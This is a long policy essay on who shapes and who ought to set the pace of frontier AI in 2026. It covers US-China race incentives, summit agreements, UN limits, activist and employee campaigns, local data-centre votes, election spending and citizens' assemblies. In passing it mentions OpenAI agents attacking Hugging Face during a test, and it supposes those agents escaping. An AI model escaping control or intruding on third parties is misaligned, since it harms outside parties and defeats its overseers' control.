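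Critics of a long halt say it would deprive people of medicines and economic growth if more capable AI would have been safe. Training runs could also grow suddenly when a halt ends. If companies keep buying chips during a two-year cap and would otherwise have increased training compute fourfold each year, they could carry out runs 16 times larger the day it lifts. Lifting the cap gradually or limiting chip production would reduce that jump. The MIRI team's agreement would last until development could proceed safely, so governments would still have to decide what evidence of safety is good enough, which is also an unsolved problem for a checkpoint.

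The United States would also have trouble joining. A formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all vote, and Democrats will have 56 seats in January. The MIRI team conceded that the political will for its agreement did not yet exist.

### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

Rivalry between the United States and China is the usual reason for dismissing all of these plans. As Mint puts it, even if a pause were feasible in principle, there would be little hope of sustaining it, because both countries desperately fear falling behind. Trump has long argued that regulation would inhibit American innovation and help China lead. Bessent thinks American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

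This is a serious argument against the United States stopping alone for a long time. If China built equally dangerous models a year later, the world would have gained a year, and the United States would have lost influence over how anyone used those models. The argument is much weaker against a limit that binds both countries, provided each can catch the other cheating.

One reply is that both countries share the risk, because an AI system that nobody can control would endanger China whether an American or a Chinese company built it. But how much a government would give up depends on how large it thinks the danger is. Suppose it values winning the race safely at 1, a safe victory by its rival at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If both countries slow down, each has an equal chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%, so slowing down is worth 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. If the government cheats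 while its rival slows down, it is certain to win unless there is a disaster, but the risk of disaster rises to *d*, so cheating is worth 1 − *d*. Cheating is the better choice for that government unless *d* is above about 29%.

If the government minded less about losing, and valued its rival's safe victory at 0.8, it would no longer gain from cheating once the risk reached about 15%. These numbers are invented, but a government that thinks the risk is 5% or 10% could sincerely want an agreement and also want to break it, and verification has to remove that temptation.

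Another reply is that there is a race, but the leader can slow down somewhat without falling behind. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If Chinese progress continued unchanged, a seven-month American delay would use up a seven-month lead. The delay would be the same if the companies stopped completely for seven months or worked at half speed for 14.

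That is shorter than the one or two extra years that Amodei wanted. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed down, which they might because they learn from American models and have fewer advanced chips. If the loss of new American models halved their speed, a complete American stop could last 14 months before they caught up, but no one has measured that effect. Theft could shorten the time, because a country that stole the latest weights would close the gap at once. Amodei's requests for chip controls and better protection of model weights make more sense as parts of this plan than as separate policies.

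A lead can therefore give a country months for safety work, but probably not years. A rival could also catch up and ignore what the leader has learned, so even a country with a comfortable lead would eventually need an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk before the leaders met, but that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published separate accounts.

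In the American account, summarised in The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026), the United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and would create a communication channel for incidents. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention that agreement and refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two accounts otherwise match in substance, and neither includes a promise to slow anything down.

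In November Bessent said the Americans wanted each side to use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

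In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff did not connect the intrusion to their agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese officials would have seen an attack from American machines, and before 20 July no American official could have told them it was an accident. A channel would help only if companies reported quickly to the people who staffed it.

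The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA reported that Trump told the wider summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that "we have to be careful" with the technology. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

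Trump went further at the White House the next day, saying that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would require, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails might be a ban on a few dangerous uses, shared testing methods or limits on development, but only limits on development would directly slow frontier AI development.

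Bessent described a more specific understanding the same day, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to define a "major" operation and decide whether a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. The understanding concerns the use of AI, so both countries could comply with it while developing models as fast as they like.

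The American chip rule of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the summit would not change America's decision to compete strategically with China. The restrictions protect the American lead that could allow a delay in AI development, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back. The United States could in principle offer China more chips in return for inspections of how it uses them, but neither government has publicly proposed this.

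ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This is a fair argument for the channel and the dialogue, because officials who know one another and agree on what counts as an incident would be better placed to negotiate inspections later. For now, the two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and Trump has promised limits that neither side has described.

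### What UN bodies can and cannot do

The United Nations could extend such an agreement to more countries, but it cannot force one on the two leading AI powers. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but these need nine of its 15 votes and no veto, and either the United States or China can veto them. If the two agreed on a limit, the Council could extend it to countries that might otherwise host illegal data centres.

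No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations. The Assembly can open a treaty for signature over American or Chinese objections, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. If the United States and China stayed out, it would not bind the countries where almost all frontier developers are based.

In August 2025 the Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. The panel assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

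Countries that distrust both American companies and Chinese officials might accept the panel's estimate of how quickly algorithms improve, and a treaty could use that estimate to adjust a compute cap each year. But the panel cannot inspect a data centre or demand a company's test results. A UN agency could do so only if governments agreed to let its inspectors in, as they have with nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

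## What activists, employees and local voters have changed

Governments and companies hold all the formal powers described so far. Many people conclude that activists and other small groups cannot govern the pace of AI, though few say so in those words. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, called the campaigners' political strategy "hopelessly confused" and said it could not possibly work. In PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026), the commentator John Stossel argued that innovation would not stop if American companies slowed down. After the November elections, Jesse Hunt, who speaks for the industry-funded political group Leading the Future, said that AI regulation needs 60 Senate votes, so any "group, staff member, or failed candidate" who wants it must build a broad coalition, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million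 Midterm Fight*.

In September, Trump complained about "negative forces" asking to slow AI down. He told reporters that they "shouldn't be bringing it up" and were warning of things that wouldn't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*). He also dismissed calls for guardrails as a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*. He disputed their warnings and their right to press for a slowdown, but he did not say they were powerless, and a president has little reason to attack people who can't affect anything.

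Small groups might lack the power to change the pace of AI, or they might have the power but no right to use it. Whether they have the power can be checked against events, but timing alone is weak evidence, because so much happened in 2026 that almost any protest was soon followed by something its organisers wanted. The evidence is stronger when a decision-maker cites the campaign as a reason, or when the campaign produces a vote with legal force.

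### Petitions and protests since 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Nothing suggests that the letter delayed a model. No company released a clearly better one in the six months that followed, but Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, and he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

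In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied publicly to the letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed with its main message, and promised rules for the most powerful models. Because they named the letter, its influence on them is clear, but ChatGPT had already made such models a political issue, and Parliament might have written the rules anyway.

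PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful systems and protests outside AI companies. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety promise over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. That is an achievement for a small organisation, but no frontier developer has said it stopped training because of a PauseAI protest.

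In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Less than a year later, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. The similarity alone doesn't prove that the politicians took their demand from the statement.

Campaigners can point to a clearer result in California, where outside organisations may formally sponsor a bill. Encode AI, which began as a student campaign, co-sponsored SB 53, which became law but does not require developers to slow down.

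### Whether safety campaigns sped up the race

Landau-Taylor accuses safety campaigners of speeding up AI development. He says they persuaded ambitious people to try to build superintelligence by arguing that it was possible and would be enormously powerful. Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute now called MIRI, met a founder of DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed a safety letter at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded much of the safety movement, directed $30 million to OpenAI. The movement also spent years helping AI labs recruit researchers.

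Landau-Taylor adds that this was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their warnings might speed up the research, and both thought it entirely plausible.

These links connect named people to particular sums of money, so they are better evidence than one event simply following another. But they can't show how AI would have developed without the campaigners. Google already had its own deep-learning team, and its researchers published the transformer design in 2017. Someone would probably have built large language models anyway, perhaps a few years later. Still, if Landau-Taylor is even partly right, a few writers and donors changed the pace of AI, though they could not control whether it sped up or slowed down.

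He also predicted that if campaigners convinced Washington that AI was extremely powerful, the government would take over the research, most likely through the military. The record since then is mixed. The Defense Department fought Anthropic for fewer limits on the company's models, and the National Security Agency now tests models before release. But private companies still run frontier research, and the government's strongest intervention, in June, cut off users' access to two models.

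Finally, he argues that delay won't help because American institutions are getting worse and will handle AI less well in ten years than they would now. This is a good objection to delay for its own sake, but a weaker one to Amodei's plan, which relies on researchers using the time to study current models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a commentator who thought slowing down was pointless until he saw how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers he knew. The commentator now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome. The agents also speed up work on making models more capable, so the extra months help most if companies use the agents mainly for safety.

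### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published Pacing the Frontier (2026), a short statement. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Because competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

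They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Deseret News (2026) misread their request as a call to slow AI until humans could be sure of controlling it.

The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. By 12 August it had 1,376. An early count that thezvi quotes, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and those who did included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

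The letter is weak evidence that employees can push their employers, because their employers already agreed with them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two nonprofits, including Encode AI, also supported the effort. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), O'Callahan, a software developer who signed, rejected the suspicion that signatories wanted to hype their products or capture the regulators. He believed that everyone he knew on the list was sincere, which may well be true.

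John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since moved to another company, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, such knowledge makes slowing down less risky. After July, each company knew that senior staff at several others wanted the option of slowing down, and knew that the others knew it. But signing required little of them, so it was a much weaker signal than delaying a training run would be.

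Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the signatories were "softpedaling". In his view, a phrase like "emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems when many signatories feared human extinction. thezvi also wanted stronger wording, but thought the vagueness was deliberate and the reason so many people could sign.

On the day the letter appeared, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development to give society time to prepare (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The next day he said he had discussed the need for this with White House officials. OpenAI's training pause in August also followed the letter, but the attack on Hugging Face is a better explanation for it. The letter's clearest effect is on vocabulary. In September, Amodei reused its title for an essay in which he went further than the letter and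 called for a slower pace now.

The US government has not done what the letter requested. Neither the US nor the Chinese account of the two countries' September agreements mentions developing tools to control the pace of AI development.

### Resignations and pressure inside companies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, warning that AI could kill all humans. Days later, Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for a slower pace. AP wrote that their consensus "came after" the resignation, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* linked the events similarly.

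The events did happen in that order, but that doesn't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind. Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and neither of the two reasons he gave for his essay involved Coxon. Coxon may have drawn more public attention to the subject, or made the chief executives speak sooner than they otherwise would have.

An earlier departure had a more definite result. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this put shares worth most of his family's wealth at risk. After journalists exposed these agreements, OpenAI stopped using them and released most former employees from theirs. SB 53 later protected some employees who report catastrophic risks. Former staff can now speak more freely about safety, which may help regulators, but OpenAI did not slow its model training as a result.

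Employees also seem to have affected political money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. He withdrew the second donation amid heavy protest from OpenAI staff, who objected to the group's campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. NDTV Profit gives no statement from Brockman about his reasons. But the staff were objecting to the cause he was funding, so their protest is much more closely linked to his decision than Coxon's resignation is to Amodei's essay. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, so those researchers can threaten to leave, which gives them leverage that outside protesters lack.

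### Votes on data centres

A town can often decide whether a company may build a data centre there, though it has no say over how the company trains its models. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures for the year, and by November there were dozens.

Published totals differ, mainly because they cover different periods or types of measure. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, with voters choosing new limits in 40 of them. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports Ballotpedia's total of 50, which covers the whole year. Voters had decided 47 of those by 4 November, 46 in favour of limits. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) includes a consulting firm's count of 44 results in favour of restrictions and one against.

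Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) has a lower figure because it counts communities rather than measures, and voters in Wilmington rejected four zoning changes. The exception in every count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters turned down a requirement for extra review of large industrial projects.

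The measures range from outright bans to a 180-day pause that Maine voters approved. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The most common limit in the Midwest is a cap of 25 megawatts.

A 25-megawatt cap would rule out a frontier-sized data centre such as Colossus 2, which uses nearly 40 times as much power. But 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 H100 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over five months. The cap, which towns chose because of their electricity supply, is therefore a poor limit on dangerous training.

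Most opponents of data centres aren't trying to slow AI. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 28% of respondents raised environmental concerns when asked to explain their views, and 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she did not oppose AI in general.

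The NBC exit poll asked about AI and data centres together. 23% of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% a major factor, for the widely quoted total of 56%. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, add that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. But the issue ranked last of the five in the poll, far behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Because the question combined AI and data centres, the results also can't show how many voters feared superintelligence rather than higher electricity bills.

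Politicians have responded all the same. In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre. Crowell & Moring reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would protect other customers from the cost of powering data centres. The vote came six days after the election, but senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election result can at most have helped it advance.

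### Whether local limits slow AI or move it elsewhere

The November votes will have little near-term effect on computing power. Ohio has more than 200 data centre projects planned or under construction, and those that have permits or are already being built will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). State law often protects projects that officials have already approved. But in June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, stopping at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

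A company turned away by one town can try another. Analysts told Reuters that projects might move to other states, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Moving delays a project, since the company needs new land and a new electricity connection. Owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents, according to National Law Review. Local limits could therefore make computing power more expensive for everyone, and a frontier developer can afford the increase more easily than a university.

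A statewide limit is harder to avoid than a local one. Conserve Ohio, a citizens' group, wants a vote in 2027 on a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had said his pause was "in name only" and promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes protections.

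Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. Suppose a lasting halt there cut national computing power by a quarter, and none of the projects moved elsewhere. If computing power would otherwise double every year, the country would reach any given level about five months late (log(1/0.75) / log 2 years). If it would otherwise quadruple every year, the delay would be two and a half months. If half the lost capacity moved to other states, the delays would shrink to about ten weeks and five weeks.

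Even these figures are probably too high for frontier developers, who could outbid other customers for the remaining computing power. Many of the Texas projects would also never have opened, so stopping them does not slow AI. Developers there have asked for roughly 200 gigawatts of electricity, more than twice the highest demand the state's grid has ever met, and Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Broadband Breakfast there was "literally no way" to supply it.

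Limits in many large states at once would have more effect, since companies would run out of good places to move to. Some might then build abroad, though Trump threatened after the election to penalise American companies that do. Local voters can raise the price of computing power and delay some of it, but they can't choose which models get less of it.

### Election spending

Groups on both sides of the argument over regulation also tried to influence who writes the laws by spending on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter ones, spent more than $63 million. Half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee had raised came from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

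NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates (85%) won, with two races not yet called. Ten of Public First's 17 (59%) won. These rates mostly reflect which candidates each group picked, since Leading the Future funded many in safe seats. Its riskier picks did badly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina.

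Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Bores in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him and won, even though Public First spent $15 million for him. The victory also worked against the industry group by mobilising safety campaigners and setting off the protest at OpenAI. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Both might have won without its help, since they were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats.

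Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Its spending may have had more effect on legislators it never targeted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argued that the group meant to "intimidate" them into avoiding the subject, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Any such effect is hard to measure, since there is no easy way to count bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce.

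The Senate's 60-vote rule makes it easier for either group to block a law than to pass one. This helps protect developers from a federal limit on how fast they develop AI, but it also makes it harder for Leading the Future to get Congress to override state AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

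## Who ought to decide the pace

Companies, officials and voters can all affect how fast AI develops, but that does not settle who should decide the pace. In medicine, the patient decides whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon may know better than anyone whether it will work.

### Standards for a decision-maker

People who argue about this usually appeal to one or more of five standards:

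- *Consent*: the people affected have agreed to the decision, or at least to the way of choosing who makes it.
- *Competence*: the decision-maker understands the technology and its likely effects.
- *Accountability*: others can demand reasons, reverse a bad decision and remove the person who made it.
- *Freedom from conflicts of interest*: the decision-maker doesn't gain personally from one answer.
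- *Timeliness*: the decision comes early enough to matter.

These standards conflict. Consulting everyone takes time, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Consent is the hardest standard to apply, because an AI disaster or an AI-designed medicine would affect people in every country. The all-affected principle in political theory would give a farmer in Kenya some say over a training run in Texas. Critics of the principle reply that almost any decision affects somebody abroad, so no government could work that way.

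### Company leaders and markets

Company leaders have the best claim to competence and speed, because they see test results first and can stop a training run the same day. Democracy Without Borders quotes Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as saying he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". The White House has at times left the choice to them. After Amodei's September essay, David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

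AI companies have a conflict of interest in setting the pace. "You would not let Exxon decide how to regulate" oil, Isabelle Freiling, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, told KSL. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in the company's way. Amodei accepts that companies shouldn't have the last word. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published by Obsolete, quotes an exchange in which CBS asked him whether he would give up the technology to government. He said he would to "the right combination of governments", then weakened that to "some kind of oversight".

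If markets set the pace, no small group makes the decision. Millions of customers, workers and investors each act on what they know, and a company that releases unreliable models loses business. But purchases reflect only what buyers want, and the risk also falls on people who bought nothing. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to OpenAI's July test. People with more money also have more influence in a market.

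### Presidents and legislatures

In September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). There is a serious argument for this. The whole country votes for a president, and voters know whom to blame. The president also sees classified intelligence and can act within hours, as the administration did against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

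But this guardrail depends on the president's judgement, and anyone who accepts it for Trump has to accept it for his successor. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can punish his party but not him. The next president takes office in January 2029. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will have doubled about six times by then. One person's judgement can also be inconsistent. Mitt Romney, a former Republican senator, complained that the United States had rushed AI without safeguards to stay ahead of China, yet sold China the chips it needed to catch up.

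Legislatures have a stronger claim to public consent. Their members represent places and parties that disagree, they argue in public, and a later majority can repeal a mistake. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. She would have to persuade a majority to support either measure, and her constituents can vote her out.

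Congress can move quickly when its members agree. In March 2020 it passed a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency. Still, the usual objection to having legislatures set the pace of AI development is that they are slow. Amodei once suggested that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values, but added that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". Legislatures look slow partly because his own industry moves so fast.

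### Expert agencies and international bodies

An expert agency could judge a model faster and better than Congress could. Americans may prefer such an agency. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle AI guardrails.

However, expertise can settle only part of the question of how fast AI should develop. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that advanced AI will end humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) points out that this means an 80% to 90% chance of survival. Experts can dispute the estimate, but their training doesn't tell them how much danger a society should accept in return for earlier cures. Congress required drug companies to prove that their medicines are safe and effective, and left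 the Food and Drug Administration to judge each drug. A similar division of authority would suit AI, provided the AI regulator could resist pressure from the companies it oversees.

International bodies have the best claim to speak for people outside the United States and China. According to The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. Most countries therefore share the risk but control little of the technology. The newspaper's article proposes voluntary pledges first, then binding rules and an international enforcement body.

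The objection to such bodies is that they represent governments, many of them not freely elected, and that voters cannot easily remove the bodies' officials. Amodei's combination of democratic governments would avoid the first problem, but only by leaving out China, whose cooperation a global limit needs most.

### Landemore's global assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to decide through a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery. Members would hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups and make recommendations. She has argued elsewhere for a political system run entirely by rotating groups of citizens, according to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026). Her AI proposal is more modest because governments and companies would keep their powers.

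In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, treat the race as an assurance game and think the players need verification and a witness they all believe. They argue that evaluators hired by AI companies, using the companies' own danger thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. So they propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

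Tang has described a design that combines an assembly of randomly selected members, local meetings for the many people who were not selected, and some direct democracy. Tang says that random groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions. The statistics support this when one side has a clear majority. If 60% of people favoured a slower pace, a randomly selected assembly of 150 people would have a majority for it about 99% of the time. If only 52% did, it would have one about 66% of the time, or 89% with 1,000 members.

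Organisers have already run a global lottery, for the 2021 Global Assembly on climate. A computer picked 100 places, weighted by population. Local groups then recruited candidates nearby, and a draw selected one from each place. A global assembly of 1,000 chosen this way would have about 42 American and 170 Chinese members. That is fair by population, but it would be hard to persuade the US government to accept it, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government.

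**What the assembly would decide.** Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay from August, proposes a global constitution for AI. It would set out what people want from the technology, what it must never do and who should govern it. She, Andrew Sorota and Tang had earlier called for in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. She now fears there may not be time, so she would begin with three stages that run at different speeds:

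- AI companies would use their chatbots to question hundreds of millions of people. Several models would then draft a statement, with results broken down by region, within months.
- People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
- Countries would hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

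No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners cite the declaration, and countries that ignore it damage their reputations. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and to chips or computing power on favourable terms.

That threat would work better on countries that need chips than on the United States. American companies depend on Taiwanese factories, but Taiwan is unlikely to withhold its chips because it relies on American military support. The comparison with human rights also suggests a long wait, since the UN adopted the declaration in 1948 and the two main treaties that turned it into law didn't take effect until 1976.

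### What earlier assemblies achieved

The fastest stage of Landemore's plan is technically possible. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. But that survey only reached people who already used Claude, and in Landemore's plan the companies would be asking the public about their own product. She admits the result would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation that found models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She would use models from several companies, record their disagreements, and have people check the result later.

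Slower assemblies have produced more authoritative results. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly began considering abortion in November 2016 and recommended ending the constitutional ban. In a referendum 18 months after the assembly took up the issue, 66.4% of voters agreed. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow more than 20-fold in 18 months, so an assembly on that timetable could settle principles but not judge individual models.

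Citizens' assemblies have handled technical subjects well when experts advised them. In the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, 150 people spent seven weekends turning an emissions target into 149 proposals. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes a sensible limit on an assembly's role. An assembly could decide how much risk society should bear, set bounds for emergency action in advance, and later judge whether officials kept to them. It should leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, who can work quickly and handle information that would be dangerous to share. Under this division, an assembly might have decided before July what OpenAI had to do if its agents escaped, but specialists would have investigated the Hugging Face attack.

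Enforcement is the larger problem. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the French assembly's proposals "without filter", but he rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened others. The assembly's members later rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. In Brussels, assemblies on city policy seat 45 citizens with 15 members of the regional parliament. Internazionale reports that elected politicians still decide whether to adopt most of what such assemblies recommend.

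Taiwan had quicker results in 2024 with an assembly on scam advertisements made with AI. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, and organisers chose 447 people to match the population, according to Tang. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, and a proposal advanced only if everyone in the group could live with it. Within about four months, the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to disclose who pays for their advertisements. But the government already wanted to act, and few people defend scams. On the pace of AI, the same rule would probably eliminate both a complete halt and unlimited development in any group that included a committed supporter of each.

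In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier proposes a smaller assembly with more direct influence. One hundred randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. Developers would have to adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. This would give the assembly's choices some force without a treaty, though a company could refuse and lose only its government business. The constitutions would govern how models behave, and an assembly would need a different mandate to control how fast companies develop them.

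Some democrats object to lotteries altogether. The Nation's review *Can We Save Democracy?* accuses Landemore of trying to rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it". Under her wider plan, people not chosen by lottery could not vote out those who were. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars should pay more attention to enduring publics, the large groups whose opinions shape politics over time, than to small temporary assemblies.

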